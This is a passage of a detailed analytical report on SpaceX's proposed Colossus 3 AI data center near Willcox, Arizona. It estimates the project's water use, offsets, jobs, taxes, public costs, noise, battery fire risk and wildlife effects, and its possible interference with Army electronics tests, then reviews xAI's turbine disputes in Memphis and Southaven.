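Construction would probably use the most water on the site. Crews spray bare ground to keep dust down, and SpaceX would clear hundreds of acres beside a dry lakebed. If ten trucks carrying 4,000 gallons each emptied their tanks five times a day, 250 days a year, they would use about 150 acre-feet a year. That is at least 15 times the finished campus's routine use, and the spraying could continue for years because SpaceX plans four phases. The trucks' annual use would still be only about 0.1 percent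 of the basin's annual overdraft.

The application proposes using the power plant's treated wastewater or "other water brought to the site," in De Leon's words, for construction, dust control and the first fill. If contractors bought the other water from an existing well nearby, it would come from the same aquifer even though SpaceX hadn't drilled anything. Trucking in 6 million gallons for the first fill would take about 1,200 loads in 5,000-gallon tankers.

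Plants with cooling towers produce wastewater because evaporation leaves minerals behind. Operators reuse the water until it gets too salty, then drain some and add fresh water. In the neighboring Douglas basin, the state requires steam plants to reuse water until its minerals are 15 times as concentrated as in the original supply. A plant that does this drains about one gallon for every 14 it evaporates. If Apache evaporates 3,000 acre-feet a year and meets the same standard, it would produce roughly 200 acre-feet of wastewater a year. That would be enough for the first fill and a typical year of dust control, but not for regular hot-weather sprays.

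The wastewater would need thorough treatment before it went into the cooling loops, because minerals can clog the narrow channels in the plates on the chips. Whether using it would spare the aquifer depends on where it goes now. If it sits in ponds until it evaporates, the campus could take it without reducing the basin's groundwater. If some of it soaks back into the ground, taking it would reduce recharge, and if the plant could reuse it, taking it would mean more pumping.

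### Water at the power plants

The largest use missing from SpaceX's estimate is the water needed to generate the campus's electricity, a use Mayes raised. Her figures for a one-gigawatt gas plant work out to 150 to 283 gallons taken in per megawatt-hour, most of which evaporates if the plant has cooling towers. A reasonable estimate for evaporation at an efficient gas plant with cooling towers is about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. At 42 million megawatt-hours a year, that comes to 8.4 billion gallons, or about 26,000 acre-feet.

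The campus's total water use depends heavily on which plants supply its power. Coal plants with cooling towers evaporate about 600 gallons of water per megawatt-hour, while gas plants with dry cooling need only a few. Wind turbines use almost no water, and solar panels need a little for washing.

| Power supply at full build-out | Water evaporated per year |
|---|---|
| 80% gas and 20% coal, with cooling towers | About 36,000 acre-feet |
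| All gas, with cooling towers | About 26,000 acre-feet |
| 70% solar and wind, 30% gas with cooling towers | About 8,000 acre-feet |
| All gas, with dry cooling | About 400 acre-feet |

Data centers across Arizona took about 10,200 acre-feet from local water systems in 2025, according to an analyst in *Data centers guzzle Arizona’s water and power. We calculated how much*. Generating power for Colossus 3 would use more water than all those data centers took directly, unless most of that power came from solar, wind or dry-cooled plants. The lower figures are not assured without a written commitment to renewable power.

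Water use also depends on how the power is generated, as Project Jupiter shows. Its gas turbines would have raised water use to nearly a million gallons a day, according to Fortune (2026). Oracle then switched to fuel cells, and it now says the cells and the data center together will use about 11 million gallons in closed loops, which is about what the earlier plan would have used in 11 days.

Water use at distant power plants harms the environment, but it wouldn't necessarily affect people near Willcox. A plant in New Mexico might pump groundwater from a different basin. The Palo Verde nuclear plant west of Phoenix uses treated city wastewater for cooling. Adding these plants' water use to that of the campus's restrooms and calling the total "water use in Willcox" would be misleading.

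Apache is the exception. The basin has no reliable rivers or lakes, and the state lists power generation among the basin's industrial water uses, so the plant almost certainly uses groundwater. If AEPCO ran Apache more to meet the higher demand, raising its annual output by 30 percent of its maximum, the plant would generate about 1.6 million more megawatt-hours a year and evaporate roughly 1,000 to 3,000 more acre-feet of water, depending on which units ran. That is at least 100 times the campus's routine use, and up to 2 percent of the basin's overdraft.

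State rules may limit the increase. An industrial user's right based on past pumping equals the most it pumped in any one year between October 2019 and October 2024. If AEPCO holds such a right, it couldn't pump more than that in a year without getting more water rights, which it could buy. Neighbors worried about their wells could ask AEPCO how much Apache pumps now, how much it has a right to pump, and whether it expects to run the plant more once the campus opens.

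### Is it fair to say "no industrial water use"?

SpaceX's phrase is close to true of the finished campus on an ordinary day, but not of the whole project. Filling a data center's cooling loops and spraying a construction site are both industrial uses of water by any normal meaning of the term, and the state's examples of industrial groundwater rights include construction. The phrase also leaves out the water used to generate electricity, which would probably be by far the largest amount.

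"No evaporative cooling" would be more accurate and still a strong selling point in this basin. Cochise County (2026) told its officials in a February briefing that a data center can use as much water as 1,000 to 2,000 households. It listed air cooling and closed loops as remedies, and SpaceX is proposing both.

### What Willcox's offset would require

SpaceX could easily offset its routine use of 10 acre-feet a year twice over, as the City of Willcox has asked, by paying farmers to pump less. Mayes expects Riverview to save more than 100,000 acre-feet over 15 years by taking 2,000 acres out of production, or about 3.3 acre-feet per acre each year. At that rate, SpaceX would need to retire about six acres to save 20 acre-feet a year. Even if it paid farmers $1,000 an acre every year, the offset would cost about $6,000 annually.

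The cost depends on which water the city counts:

| Water counted | Twice that amount | Farmland to retire |
|---|---|---|
| Routine use of 10 acre-feet a year | 20 acre-feet a year | 6 acres |
| Construction at 150 acre-feet a year | 300 acre-feet a year | About 90 acres, during construction |
| Extra evaporation at Apache of 1,000–3,000 acre-feet a year | 2,000–6,000 acre-feet a year | About 600–1,800 acres |
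| All power plants, at 26,000 acre-feet a year | 52,000 acre-feet a year | About 16,000 acres |

Offsetting the water use in the last row would take more than a fifth of the basin's roughly 75,000 irrigated acres. That would be hard to justify, since most of the water would be used elsewhere. Including any extra pumping at Apache makes much more sense, because that pumping would lower the water table that local farms and households depend on.

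An offset works only if the farmer would otherwise have used the water. Paying a farmer not to irrigate a field that is already idle saves nothing, and neither does paying for a cut that the state's plan would require anyway. Some irrigation water also soaks back into the aquifer, so retiring an acre saves less water than was pumped onto it. Asking for offsets equal to twice the campus's use would leave a margin for that. The current rules would also help, because a farmer who retires one field generally can't start irrigating new land in its place.

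Large offsets could hurt the farm economy. John Boelts, president of the Arizona Farm Bureau, worried in the summer that outsiders would "buy and dry" farms in the basin (buy them for their water and stop growing crops). An offset of 1,800 acres might justify that fear, though one of six acres wouldn't. At 1,800 acres, SpaceX would also compete with farmers who want to buy or rent the same land.

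## Jobs, taxes and public costs

At $1,000 an acre, even the 1,800-acre offset would cost SpaceX about $2 million a year, far less than it expects to pay in local taxes. SpaceX's tax forecasts are plausible, and the taxes would be a lot of money for Cochise County. But most residents would probably get a smaller property tax cut than the 20 percent SpaceX has advertised, and thousands of construction workers would arrive before SpaceX paid most of its property tax.

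### SpaceX's estimates beside the county's size

Cochise County has about 125,000 residents, and roughly 50,000 of them have jobs. The county government's budget is around $300 million a year, including about $30 million from its own property tax. School districts, Cochise College, cities and special districts also tax property, bringing total property tax in the county to perhaps $130 million a year. These figures are approximate, but close enough to show the scale of SpaceX's forecasts.

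| Estimate | Where SpaceX gave it | Compared with the county |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 permanent jobs, including on-site contractors | Application | 2% of current jobs |
| About 5,500 construction workers at the peak | Application | 11% of current jobs |
| $30–100 million in new property tax, presumably per year | Community meeting, 4 November | 23–77% of all property tax now |
| 20% cut in residents' property taxes | The same meeting | About $26 million if it applied to every bill |
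| One-time sales tax gain of $250 million | Application | Most of a year's county budget |

All five estimates come from SpaceX, and nobody appears to have checked them independently. The county may struggle to check them alone. *Before Breaking Ground*, a Federation of American Scientists guide to data center policy, draws on interviews with local officials around the country. Nearly all of them had wondered who else had dealt with the same problems, and they relied mostly on informal calls to other places.

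SpaceX's $50 billion figure for the whole project is also uncertain. De Leon notes that the application gives no total. AI chips and servers commonly cost around $30 billion per gigawatt, so equipping all 6 gigawatts could cost $180 billion. The $50 billion therefore probably covers buildings, cooling and power equipment but few of the chips, which greatly affects the tax estimates.

### How many jobs, and for whom

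A thousand permanent jobs is plausible but on the high side for buildings of this size. Meta's data center campus in Prineville, Oregon, has about 4.6 million square feet of buildings, slightly more than SpaceX plans, and Meta says about 350 people work there. Colossus 3 would need more people per square foot because it would hold far more computing power and thousands of batteries that need maintenance. An estimate of 500 to 1,000 jobs seems reasonable.

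For Project Blue, a data center planned near Tucson, Pima County's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* estimated 180 permanent jobs with average salaries of $64,000. The developer is required to create only 75, at an average of $75,000, according to a column in the Arizona Daily Star. If SpaceX agreed to a minimum that was the same share of its forecast, it would have to create about 420 jobs.

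SpaceX's post on X called its 1,000 jobs "local," but De Leon did not find that word in the application's estimate. Some of the jobs could go to people who move to the county. Current residents could do many of the jobs with some training, including security, cleaning, basic repairs and replacing failed servers. Because of Fort Huachuca, the county also has an unusual number of veterans and contractors with electronics experience. If residents filled half the jobs, local employment would rise by about 1 percent.

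Some governments require hiring commitments in addition to job forecasts. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Starbase's city commission had nominated two SpaceX projects for a state program that gives tax relief to companies creating jobs in distressed areas. Companies in the program must fill a share of their new jobs with disadvantaged workers or people from those areas. Cochise County could ask for a similar share in response to residents' call for binding pledges on jobs.

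Antenori's estimate of 1,500 secondary jobs is probably too high. It assumes that each permanent job at the campus would support 1.5 others, but in a rural county, much of the spending that would support those jobs usually goes to bigger cities. Workers would do some of their shopping in Tucson, and SpaceX would buy most of its equipment from outside Arizona.

Construction would employ many more people, but only for a few years. The Phoenix Focal's *SpaceX's $50B Cochise County data center plan pits jobs against groundwater* (2026) reports a promise of 6,500 jobs, which appears to add the peak construction workforce of 5,500 to the permanent one. The county has perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 unemployed people at any time, and few of them are electricians or pipefitters. Even if SpaceX hired every local tradesperson who wanted the work, most of the construction workers would have to come from elsewhere.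 Local builders and homeowners might then have to pay more for an electrician.

### What a 20 percent tax cut would require

Arizona taxes only part of a property's value. From 2027, that part is 15 percent for most business property and 10 percent for owner-occupied homes. Local tax rates in Cochise County add up to about $12 per $100 of taxable value on average. The owner of a business building worth $1 billion would owe about $18 million a year.

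The tax on servers would be far lower. Under a 2022 change in state law, Arizona values most newly bought business equipment at about 2.5 percent of its cost, so the tax on a billion dollars' worth of servers would be only about $450,000 a year. Because Arizona writes off nearly all of the value at the start, the revenue would be low but fairly steady, whereas in many states tax revenue from a data center starts high and drops as its servers age.

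The property tax therefore depends heavily on how much of the campus the assessor treats as buildings. If $2 billion of the $50 billion counted as buildings and the rest as equipment, SpaceX would owe about $58 million a year, near the middle of the range it estimated. Another $180 billion of chips would add about $80 million a year. SpaceX's estimate looks reasonable, though it may be too low for a fully equipped campus.

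Local governments would decide whether residents' taxes fall. If they kept collecting the same total, taxes on the campus would cover part of it and everyone else's rates could drop. But Arizona's property tax limits let a county collect more when there is new construction, so officials could keep the rate the same and spend the extra money on services such as sheriff's deputies instead of cutting taxes.

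The benefit would also be uneven, because the campus would lower school taxes only in its own school district. A homeowner in Sierra Vista, for example, would see no cut in school taxes. County and college taxes, which every property owner in the county pays, make up roughly two-fifths of a typical bill, and school taxes are the largest part of the rest.

If the county and the college passed on all the savings, SpaceX's low estimate of $30 million would lower their rates by about 19 percent and the Sierra Vista homeowner's whole bill by about 7 percent. At $100 million, the bill would fall by about 17 percent. For the homeowner to save 20 percent, the campus would have to owe about $130 million at today's rates. Trettle's promise is realistic for the county's own tax, or for people in the campus's school district, but keeping it for everyone would require the campus to owe more than SpaceX's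 highest estimate.

Schools might gain less than Antenori expects. Arizona guarantees each school district a basic amount per student and counts local property tax toward it, so much of the school tax from the campus would replace state aid. The site lies outside every fire district, so unless one annexes it, the districts would share only the small tax that Arizona counties collect on all property to help fund them. SpaceX has proposed paying a fire district to serve the campus, providing its own emergency crew, or both.

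These estimates assume that SpaceX pays the ordinary tax, and it often negotiates something else:

- **Grimes County, Texas:** Commissioners exempted a planned $55 billion chip factory from property tax. SpaceX will pay $10 million at the start and then $20 million a year for 35 years, according to Moneywise's *SpaceX, targeting a $1.77 trillion valuation, just got a 100% property tax*.
- **Louisiana:** SpaceX will make payments in place of taxes, with $20 million upfront and $25 million in the first year, rising after that, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *SpaceX in Louisiana Fact Sheet* (2026).
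- **Cameron County, Texas:** In November, commissioners voted 3-2 against moving ahead with talks on a full 10-year exemption for the Starbase campus, Occhino reports. Starbase's own commission is due to consider a tax break on 9 December, the day of the Cochise hearing.

Arizona also has ways to lower the tax. Property in a foreign trade zone, a federal customs designation, can qualify for an assessment ratio of 5 percent instead of 15, which would cut the campus's property tax by two-thirds. A government can also own a building and lease it to a company, which then pays a separate tax instead of property tax. Mesa used such a lease for Google's $1 billion data center in 2019, according to the Compute Law Blog. The county could ask SpaceX to rule out both arrangements before relying on the estimate of $30 million to $100 million.

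### Sales tax and the state exemption

SpaceX appears to have calculated its $250 million estimate by applying the county's general sales tax rate of half a percent to the full $50 billion, which gives exactly that amount. If so, the estimate is too high for construction alone. Arizona taxes only 65 percent of what a construction contractor receives, so the county could collect at most about $163 million on $50 billion of construction contracts.

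Taxes on the chips could more than make up the difference. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the first phase's chips would cost $45 billion and bring the county another $225 million. SpaceX would have to replace them every few years, so the gain might not be "one-time." But SpaceX could owe the county nothing on chips it bought in another state and brought in itself, because Arizona counties generally don't tax those.

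Arizona also exempts data center equipment from state and county sales tax. The exemption cost $55.9 million in the latest fiscal year, up from $359,585 in 2017, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Arizona Data Center Tax Break Costs Soar 15,443% Since 2017* (2026). This summer lawmakers froze it through 2029 (Priest, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, 2026). Governor Katie Hobbs says the three-year freeze will save the state $57 million (Iversen, *Katie Hobbs*, 2026). That is barely more than the exemption cost in the latest year alone, presumably because data centers that already qualified can keep using it.

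Colossus 3's savings could be far larger than those. At the state's 5.6 percent rate, the tax on $45 billion of chips would be about $2.5 billion. SpaceX wants to start building in April 2027, so it would install most of the first phase's chips during the freeze. That would give it a strong reason to seek another exemption or wait until 2030 to buy some of them.

Companies filed 107 applications for the exemption in the two weeks before the freeze, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Arizona's Data Center Tax Break Moratorium Draws 107 Applications in Two Weeks* (2026). The commission should ask whether SpaceX, Tombstone Resources or anyone else filed one for this site, because an application could change the county's sales tax revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars.

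### What the county would have to pay for

Housing would probably be the hardest problem. Willcox has a little over 3,000 residents, and construction workers would outnumber them at the project's peak. If 70 percent of the workers came from beyond commuting distance, about 3,850 people would need housing. Some would live in Benson, Sierra Vista or Safford, and many would bring trailers. Landlords and motel owners would earn more, but local renters would compete with workers who often get a daily housing allowance.

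SpaceX's plan for the 206 acres west of the highway includes parking for workers but no housing. If 3,000 workers lived in trailer parks or camps in the Willcox basin and used 60 gallons a day each, they would use about 200 acre-feet of water a year. That is at least 20 times the finished campus's routine use, and most of it would come from local wells.

Traffic would be worst at shift changes. If half the workforce arrived in the same hour, with three people for every two vehicles, the site would draw about 1,800 vehicles. One lane of a two-lane highway such as U.S. 191 can carry about 1,700 an hour in good conditions. SpaceX could prevent much of the congestion by staggering shifts and running buses from Willcox and Benson.

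Trucks would do most of the damage to the roads, because a fully loaded one wears pavement as much as thousands of cars do. Floors one foot thick for all nine buildings would take about 16,000 truckloads of concrete. Each of the 6,150 Megapacks weighs around 40 tons and would need its own truck. The state maintains U.S. 191, but the county would have to repair its own roads. Rebuilding 10 miles of them at $2 million a mile would cost $20 million.

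Emergency services would also need more people. US builders report a little over two injuries per 100 workers a year, so a workforce of 5,500 would have more than 100 injuries a year. Willcox's small hospital and local ambulance crews would treat many of them. Providing two sheriff's deputies per 1,000 newcomers would require eight more deputies, at a cost of about $1 million a year. De Leon reports that the planners' conditions would require SpaceX to have its own crew for electrical and battery fires before it switched on the first batteries. This would spare local firefighters the most specialized work.

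The effect on schools would be smaller, since most construction workers don't bring their families. If newcomers took half the permanent jobs and had one school-age child for every two workers, local schools would gain about 250 students. Schools could easily absorb them if they were spread across the county, but 250 students would be a large increase for the Willcox schools alone.

These costs look manageable beside the tax revenue, but that revenue wouldn't automatically go to the places that bear them. Willcox would house many of the workers but collect no property tax from the site, which is outside the city, so the city has good reason to want its own agreement on community benefits. In its outline of the development agreement, the county aims for a project that "pays for itself," but whether Willcox benefits would depend on the terms. A payment to the towns around Colossus 3 would have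 a precedent in Louisiana, where SpaceX is giving $25 million to a community foundation for regional planning.

### If SpaceX builds only the first phase

The first phase would have a quarter of the campus's planned power. If taxes scale with power, the estimates would change roughly like this:

| Estimate | All four phases | First phase only |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs | 1,000 | 250–400 |
| Construction workers at the peak | 5,500 | Perhaps 2,000–4,000 |
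| New property tax per year | $30–100 million | $8–25 million |
| Cut in a Sierra Vista homeowner's whole bill | 7–17% | 2–6% |
| One-time sales tax | $250 million | About $60 million |

The first phase would need more than a quarter of the permanent staff, because even a small campus needs guards and technicians at all hours. Property tax revenue could also be higher than the figure in the table. If the low end of SpaceX's property tax range covers one phase and the high end covers four, as seems to be the case with its range for electricity bills, the first phase alone would bring in $30 million a year.

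If SpaceX built only part of the campus, public costs would shrink less than revenue. SpaceX would need the highway entrance, the fire crew and many of the road improvements for the first phase, and Willcox would still have to find room for a few thousand workers. If the county expanded its roads and services for nine buildings and SpaceX stopped after two or three, local taxpayers could end up maintaining more than they needed.

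## Effects on neighbors, wildlife and the Army's test range

Taxes from the campus could pay for better roads and more ambulances, but they wouldn't reduce its noise. People living within a mile or two would hear construction for years, and would probably hear the finished campus on some nights. A serious battery fire is much less likely, but residents would have only one highway out of the area. New power lines are the main danger to the cranes. The risk to the Army's electronics tests is the hardest to judge, because nobody appears to have published a study of it.

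### Noise

SpaceX wants to build around the clock. De Leon reports that Cochise County normally allows work only in the daytime on weekdays, though *Docket R26-01 Data Centers* (2026), the county's slides for the April hearing on its data center rules, also included Saturdays. Under either schedule, the exception SpaceX wants would more than double the hours in which crews could work.

Night work would let SpaceX finish sooner, and in summer concrete is easier to pour in cool air. But noise carries best on still nights, when there is little else to hear. A bulldozer makes about 85 decibels at 50 feet. Sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a mile away one bulldozer would be about 45 decibels and ten would be about 55. A quiet rural night is around 30 decibels. Planners would limit the loudest work, blasting and pile driving, to the daytime.

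Once the campus was running, most of the noise would come from fans on the coolers and batteries. The only public figure so far seems to come from a resident who said she works as an environmental noise analyst. She told the county's Local Emergency Planning Committee that each of SpaceX's Megapack batteries produces about 90 decibels of sound power (De Leon, 2026, *Emergency panel wants responder study, battery data for AI data center*). Sound power is the total sound a machine gives off, and what people hear depends on how far away they are.

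If she is right, one Megapack would produce about 18 decibels a mile away, which nobody would notice. All 6,150 running at that level would produce about 56 decibels at one mile and 50 at two. The World Health Organization's European office recommends an average of no more than 40 decibels outside homes at night.

Those are worst-case figures. The ground and air might absorb 5 to 10 decibels over the first mile, and the fans would run at full speed mainly in hot weather or when the batteries were under heavy load. Halving a fan's speed cuts its noise by about 15 decibels, so on a cool night the batteries might be barely audible a mile away.

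The coolers could be louder than the batteries. Their fans would have to move about 19 million cubic feet of air a second to remove 6 gigawatts of heat, if the air warmed by 20 degrees Fahrenheit as it passed through. SpaceX could reduce the noise by installing more fans and running them more slowly. But some of the cooling equipment could stand 80 feet high, and the 40-foot computing buildings couldn't block sound coming from above their roofs.

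Reed Spurling, who opposes the Project Blue data center near Tucson, told the Arizona Daily Star that constant low-frequency noise from cooling systems can harm people's health, unlike the daytime noise of a racetrack or shooting range. Spurling is an aerospace engineer, not a doctor, but there is good evidence that noise at night disturbs sleep, and low frequencies pass through walls more easily than high ones.

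Cochise County's rules require data centers to "minimize noise impacts beyond the property boundary" but don't set a decibel limit, so a neighbor who complained would have no numeric limit to cite. Marana, a town near Tucson, voted 5-1 in October to tighten its own noise limits for data centers (De Leon, 2026, *Marana tightens data center noise rules and adds decommissioning bonds*). Cochise County can request a noise study but doesn't automatically require one. It should request one here that covers the fans and batteries together on a still summer night.

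SpaceX has said little in response. The conditions it offered in November, as De Leon lists them, don't mention noise.

### Dust, light and heat

The scale of the work helps explain why county planners found that SpaceX couldn't fully mitigate the dust and noise. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule of thumb is that heavy construction raises about 1.2 tons of dust per acre per month. If crews were working on 200 acres at once, they would raise about 240 tons a month. Regular watering might cut that by half or more, and much of the rest would settle close to the site.

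The finest dust travels farthest and does the most harm to people's lungs. In southern Arizona, it can also carry spores of the fungus that causes valley fever, a lung infection. People at Mayes' town hall raised public health among other concerns, Mendoza reports, and dust is probably the best reason to worry about it.

To control dust, the county requires builders to water or stabilize soil, cover trucks and slow down on unpaved roads. Those measures work worst in high winds, and the emergency committee's chair said 60 mph winds aren't uncommon in that part of the valley. SpaceX could stop grading on windy days, which would protect its neighbors more than extra water trucks would.

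Light would also be worst during construction, since crews need floodlights to work at night. County rules require builders to shield the lights and point them downward, but pale ground and dust would still reflect some light into the sky, and Mount Graham's observatory is about 45 miles north. The finished campus would need much less light, mainly for security. Supervisor Antenori says SpaceX has promised to follow the county's dark-sky rules.

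The buildings would be easy to see across the flat valley, although the power plant next door already has much taller smokestacks. County rules require data centers to screen cooling equipment from roads and homes with walls, landscaping or other buildings. Screening a generator this way is practical, but an ordinary wall or row of trees would not hide coolers 80 feet high.

The coolers would also warm the air downwind. On a breezy afternoon, when air near the ground mixes with air thousands of feet up, the full campus might warm it by about 1 degree Fahrenheit. On a still night, the heat would spread through much less air, so the warming could be several degrees. But hot air rises, so much of the heat would probably pass above people's homes.

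### How a battery fire could start and spread

A lithium battery can catch fire if a cell overheats, short-circuits or has a defect. In a process called thermal runaway, chemical reactions inside the cell release heat faster than it can escape, which can heat the next cell until that one fails too. The cells also give off flammable and toxic gas. Firefighters often can't get water to the burning cells, so they usually cool the equipment nearby and let the fire burn out.

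The batteries planned for Colossus 3 would store 24 gigawatt-hours, more than seven times the capacity of Edwards & Sanborn in California, which stores about 3.3 gigawatt-hours and is one of the largest battery sites operating in the United States.

Recent fires show that the design of a site matters more than its total size:

- **Surprise, Arizona, 2019:** Gas built up inside an Arizona Public Service battery container and exploded, injuring several firefighters.
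- **Victoria, Australia, 2021:** A coolant leak started a fire in a Tesla Megapack during testing. It spread to one neighboring unit in strong wind but not to the other 210 on the site.
- **Moss Landing, California, 2022:** One of 256 Megapacks caught fire. The others survived, but authorities closed a highway and told people nearby to stay indoors.
- **Moss Landing, California, 2025:** At a different company's plant next door, fire burned more than half the batteries in a large building. Authorities ordered more than 1,000 people to leave.

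SpaceX plans to use Megapacks, which are separate outdoor units, so it would avoid the worst feature of the building that burned in 2025. A company representative told the emergency committee that SpaceX would space the units so that it "would be impossible" for a fire to spread between them. That claim is too strong, because the Australian fire spread from one Megapack to another. Tesla changed the design afterward, but the winds during that fire were well below 60 mph.

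SpaceX also said the batteries would meet NFPA 855, a national standard for their design, installation and operation. Firefighters and safety experts helped write it, according to the County of San Diego. Following the standard should make a fire less likely and easier to contain, but it can't rule one out. Even if each Megapack had a 1-in-20,000 chance of catching fire in a given year, a site with 6,150 of them would have a fire about every three years on average. Most of these fires would probably not spread beyond one unit.

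At the committee's meeting, a resident cited a plan for 2,520 batteries on 17 acres and questioned the figures. At 3.9 megawatt-hours each, those units would store only about 10 gigawatt-hours, so the plan may have shown one of several battery yards. They would also cover more than half the ground, leaving little room between rows. SpaceX has since changed its layout and has plenty of land to space the batteries farther apart. Giving each of the 6,150 units twice as much space as in the cited plan would take about 83 acres.

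### Who would respond to an emergency

The nearest fire district, Sunsites-Pearce, is about 3 miles south of the site. The committee's chair said he knew of no agency in the county that could handle a large battery fire alone. On 12 November, the committee recommended:

- an assessment of what local first responders can handle
- more information about the batteries
- an emergency plan for the site's particular hazards
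- an agreement for the local fire district to serve the site, for a fee
- permission for the committee to visit
- access for the committee and the local fire department to learn the site and train there

SpaceX accepted all six at its own expense. At the meeting, its representatives had also agreed to pay for a study of the project's effects on the county. They said the company would supply its own emergency crews, with 20 to 30 fire personnel and about 10 medical staff during construction. If the fire crew worked in three shifts, 7 to 10 people would be on duty at a time. That may be enough for one battery fire, but not for a second emergency at the same time.

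The committee needs SpaceX's cooperation because the committee's legal powers may not apply. Daniel Duchon, the county's emergency management director, said the committee can demand information and site visits only where a company stores enough of certain hazardous chemicals that it must report them. SpaceX's representatives said the site would "technically" have no hazardous materials and that batteries generally count as industrial equipment. The main chemical would be propylene glycol, an antifreeze in the cooling loops, which the chair thought was reportable.

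This partly answers Tara Clayton's question about which chemicals the campus would use. Propylene glycol isn't very toxic, and SpaceX says the floor slab would contain any leak. Sprinklers and a fire-suppression gas would protect the computing halls, but the gas wouldn't help with the outdoor batteries. Smoke from a battery fire worries me less than a spill of a more toxic coolant would, but the smoke would be harder to contain.

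Levi Garner, chief of the Sunsites-Pearce district, which also runs the area's ambulances, called construction the riskiest phase. He compared the arrival of more than 5,000 workers to adding the city of Benson. He wants SpaceX to sign a contract with local responders before it gets building permits, and to provide equipment such as water tankers and possibly a ladder truck. An emergency room nurse told the committee that the nearest top-level trauma center is about 50 miles away by air, and that the hospitals in Willcox and Benson can treat only some serious injuries.

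Antenori has suggested asking data center developers to help buy hazardous-materials trucks for local fire departments, CALO News reports. More trucks wouldn't solve the problem of relying on a single highway. If smoke closed U.S. 191, residents might not be able to leave and fire crews might not be able to get in. A sheriff's representative was already worried about having enough deputies for an evacuation.

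The emergency plan may not be ready by April, when SpaceX wants to start building. The chair estimated that the process would take at least six months and more realistically a year, so it would end between May and November 2027. The county has no grant to hire a contractor for the work, so SpaceX could save time by paying for one now.

### Cranes and shorebirds

The sandhill cranes that winter on the Willcox Playa sleep standing in shallow water, which helps protect them from coyotes. Around sunrise they fly out to feed in farm fields. Cranes are heavy and can't turn quickly, and they often fly in poor light. They may see a power line's thick wires and climb to avoid them, then hit the thin wire above that protects the line from lightning.

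The Arizona Game and Fish Department recommended burying new power lines where possible and avoiding construction from October through March. Planners adopted neither recommendation but would require wildlife surveys and consultation with the department.

Burying every line isn't realistic, because underground high-voltage lines often cost several times as much as overhead ones and the full campus would need many circuits. SpaceX could more easily bury short, lower-voltage lines on its own site. For the other lines, utilities can hang markers on the wires to make collisions less common, and choose routes that avoid the paths cranes fly between the playa and the fields. The county permit wouldn't cover transmission lines off the site, so other agencies would make many of the decisions that most affect cranes.

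SpaceX would understandably resist stopping work every winter, which would halve the time available for construction. But it could avoid the noisiest outdoor work near the playa in winter, especially around sunrise and sunset, and do more work indoors. Its planned April start would give it six months before the first sandhill cranes returned.

*SpaceX data center could disrupt famous Arizona birding area* (Davis, 2026) reports that the campus is more of a concern for wintering shorebirds than for cranes. This may be because cranes can feed across miles of farmland, while shorebirds need mud and shallow water, which are scarce in this valley. If the power plant's wastewater now keeps ponds wet, using it for construction or cooling could shrink that habitat while saving groundwater. The surveys should cover this before SpaceX chooses a water source.

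### The Army's electronics tests

Fort Huachuca, an Army post in Sierra Vista, is the county's largest employer. Its Electronic Proving Ground tests equipment such as radios, navigation systems and electronic warfare gear, which can jam an enemy's signals. These tests need places with little other radio traffic. The post told the county that the campus site is inside an Army range used for electronics testing and training.

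Servers, power supplies, batteries and fan motors give off weak radio noise. Each device is harmless at a distance, but the campus would have an enormous number of them. The noise weakens with the square of distance, so a million identical devices about 6 miles away would produce roughly as much as one device 33 feet away. Metal buildings would block some of it. High-voltage lines, wireless networks and thousands of workers' phones would add more, and large buildings could reflect the Army's own signals.

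Engineers can reduce these problems with shielding, filters and limits on wireless equipment. They would need to know which frequencies the Army uses and how much noise its tests can tolerate, and some of that may be secret. The Army's jamming tests could also disrupt wireless equipment at the campus.

The post also asked SpaceX to submit its battery systems for a Defense Department review that would cover where they come from. De Leon doesn't give the Army's reasons, but the likely reason is security. Large batteries contain networked electronics, and someone with hidden access might use them to collect signals from a test or shut equipment down. Tesla has bought Megapack cells from CATL, a Chinese company that the Defense Department put on its list of Chinese military companies in 2025. CATL denies working with the military. The cells can't collect signals, so the review should focus mainly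 on the controls and communications equipment.

SpaceX has promised to address the post's written concerns before the first building permit is issued, and county staff plan to handle the battery review then too. That is early enough to change suppliers or add filters, but a building or battery yard would be harder to move once SpaceX had designed the campus around it. The Army should therefore see the layout and equipment list as soon as possible, even if the commission approves the permit first.

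## What SpaceX's earlier data centers and finances suggest

The Army and the neighbors can judge how far to rely on SpaceX's offers partly by what it has done elsewhere. Around Memphis, SpaceX and xAI, the AI company it took over, built data centers extremely fast and more than once started before their permits were settled. SpaceX probably has the money and customers to finish the first phase of Colossus 3. All four phases would probably cost $200 billion or more, and SpaceX is unlikely to complete them all.

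### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI built Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, according to Rallies' *SpaceX Leases Memphis Data Center to Anthropic, Secures Google AI Contracts*. It then built Colossus 2 on the Mississippi border. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for its June stock offering, describes the company as the first to deploy a "gigawatt-scale AI training cluster."

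Utilities couldn't deliver that much power that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed 35 of them at Colossus 1, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. The county health department approved the 15 that July. xAI then did the same on a larger scale in Southaven, Mississippi, where it used 69 temporary turbines to power Colossus 2.

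Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in 2025 that it could run the Southaven turbines without an air permit, relying on a federal exemption for mobile generators. The civil rights group NAACP sued the company in April 2026. Federal judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case, according to *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026). She also found that the regulator had misread the law, because the turbines clearly didn't fit the exemption. The regulator replied that it isn't a party to the case and that the ruling doesn't bind it.

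No court has yet found SpaceX liable, and the company can fairly say it had the regulator's permission. But after a similar dispute in Memphis, it already knew that running turbines this way was legally risky.

SpaceX announced an agreed order with the regulator on 30 July, Larkin (2026) reported. Under the order, it must remove all 69 turbines by July 2027. SpaceXSI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates*, published under one of the AI unit's several names, gives the company's side:

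- SpaceX is replacing the temporary turbines with a 1.2-gigawatt plant of 41 permanent ones. It received an air permit for the plant in March, after more than seven months of review.
- It is paying for sound walls, silencers and quieter turbines.
- It is fitting pollution controls to all its mobile turbines.
- Monitoring shows that local air still meets federal standards.

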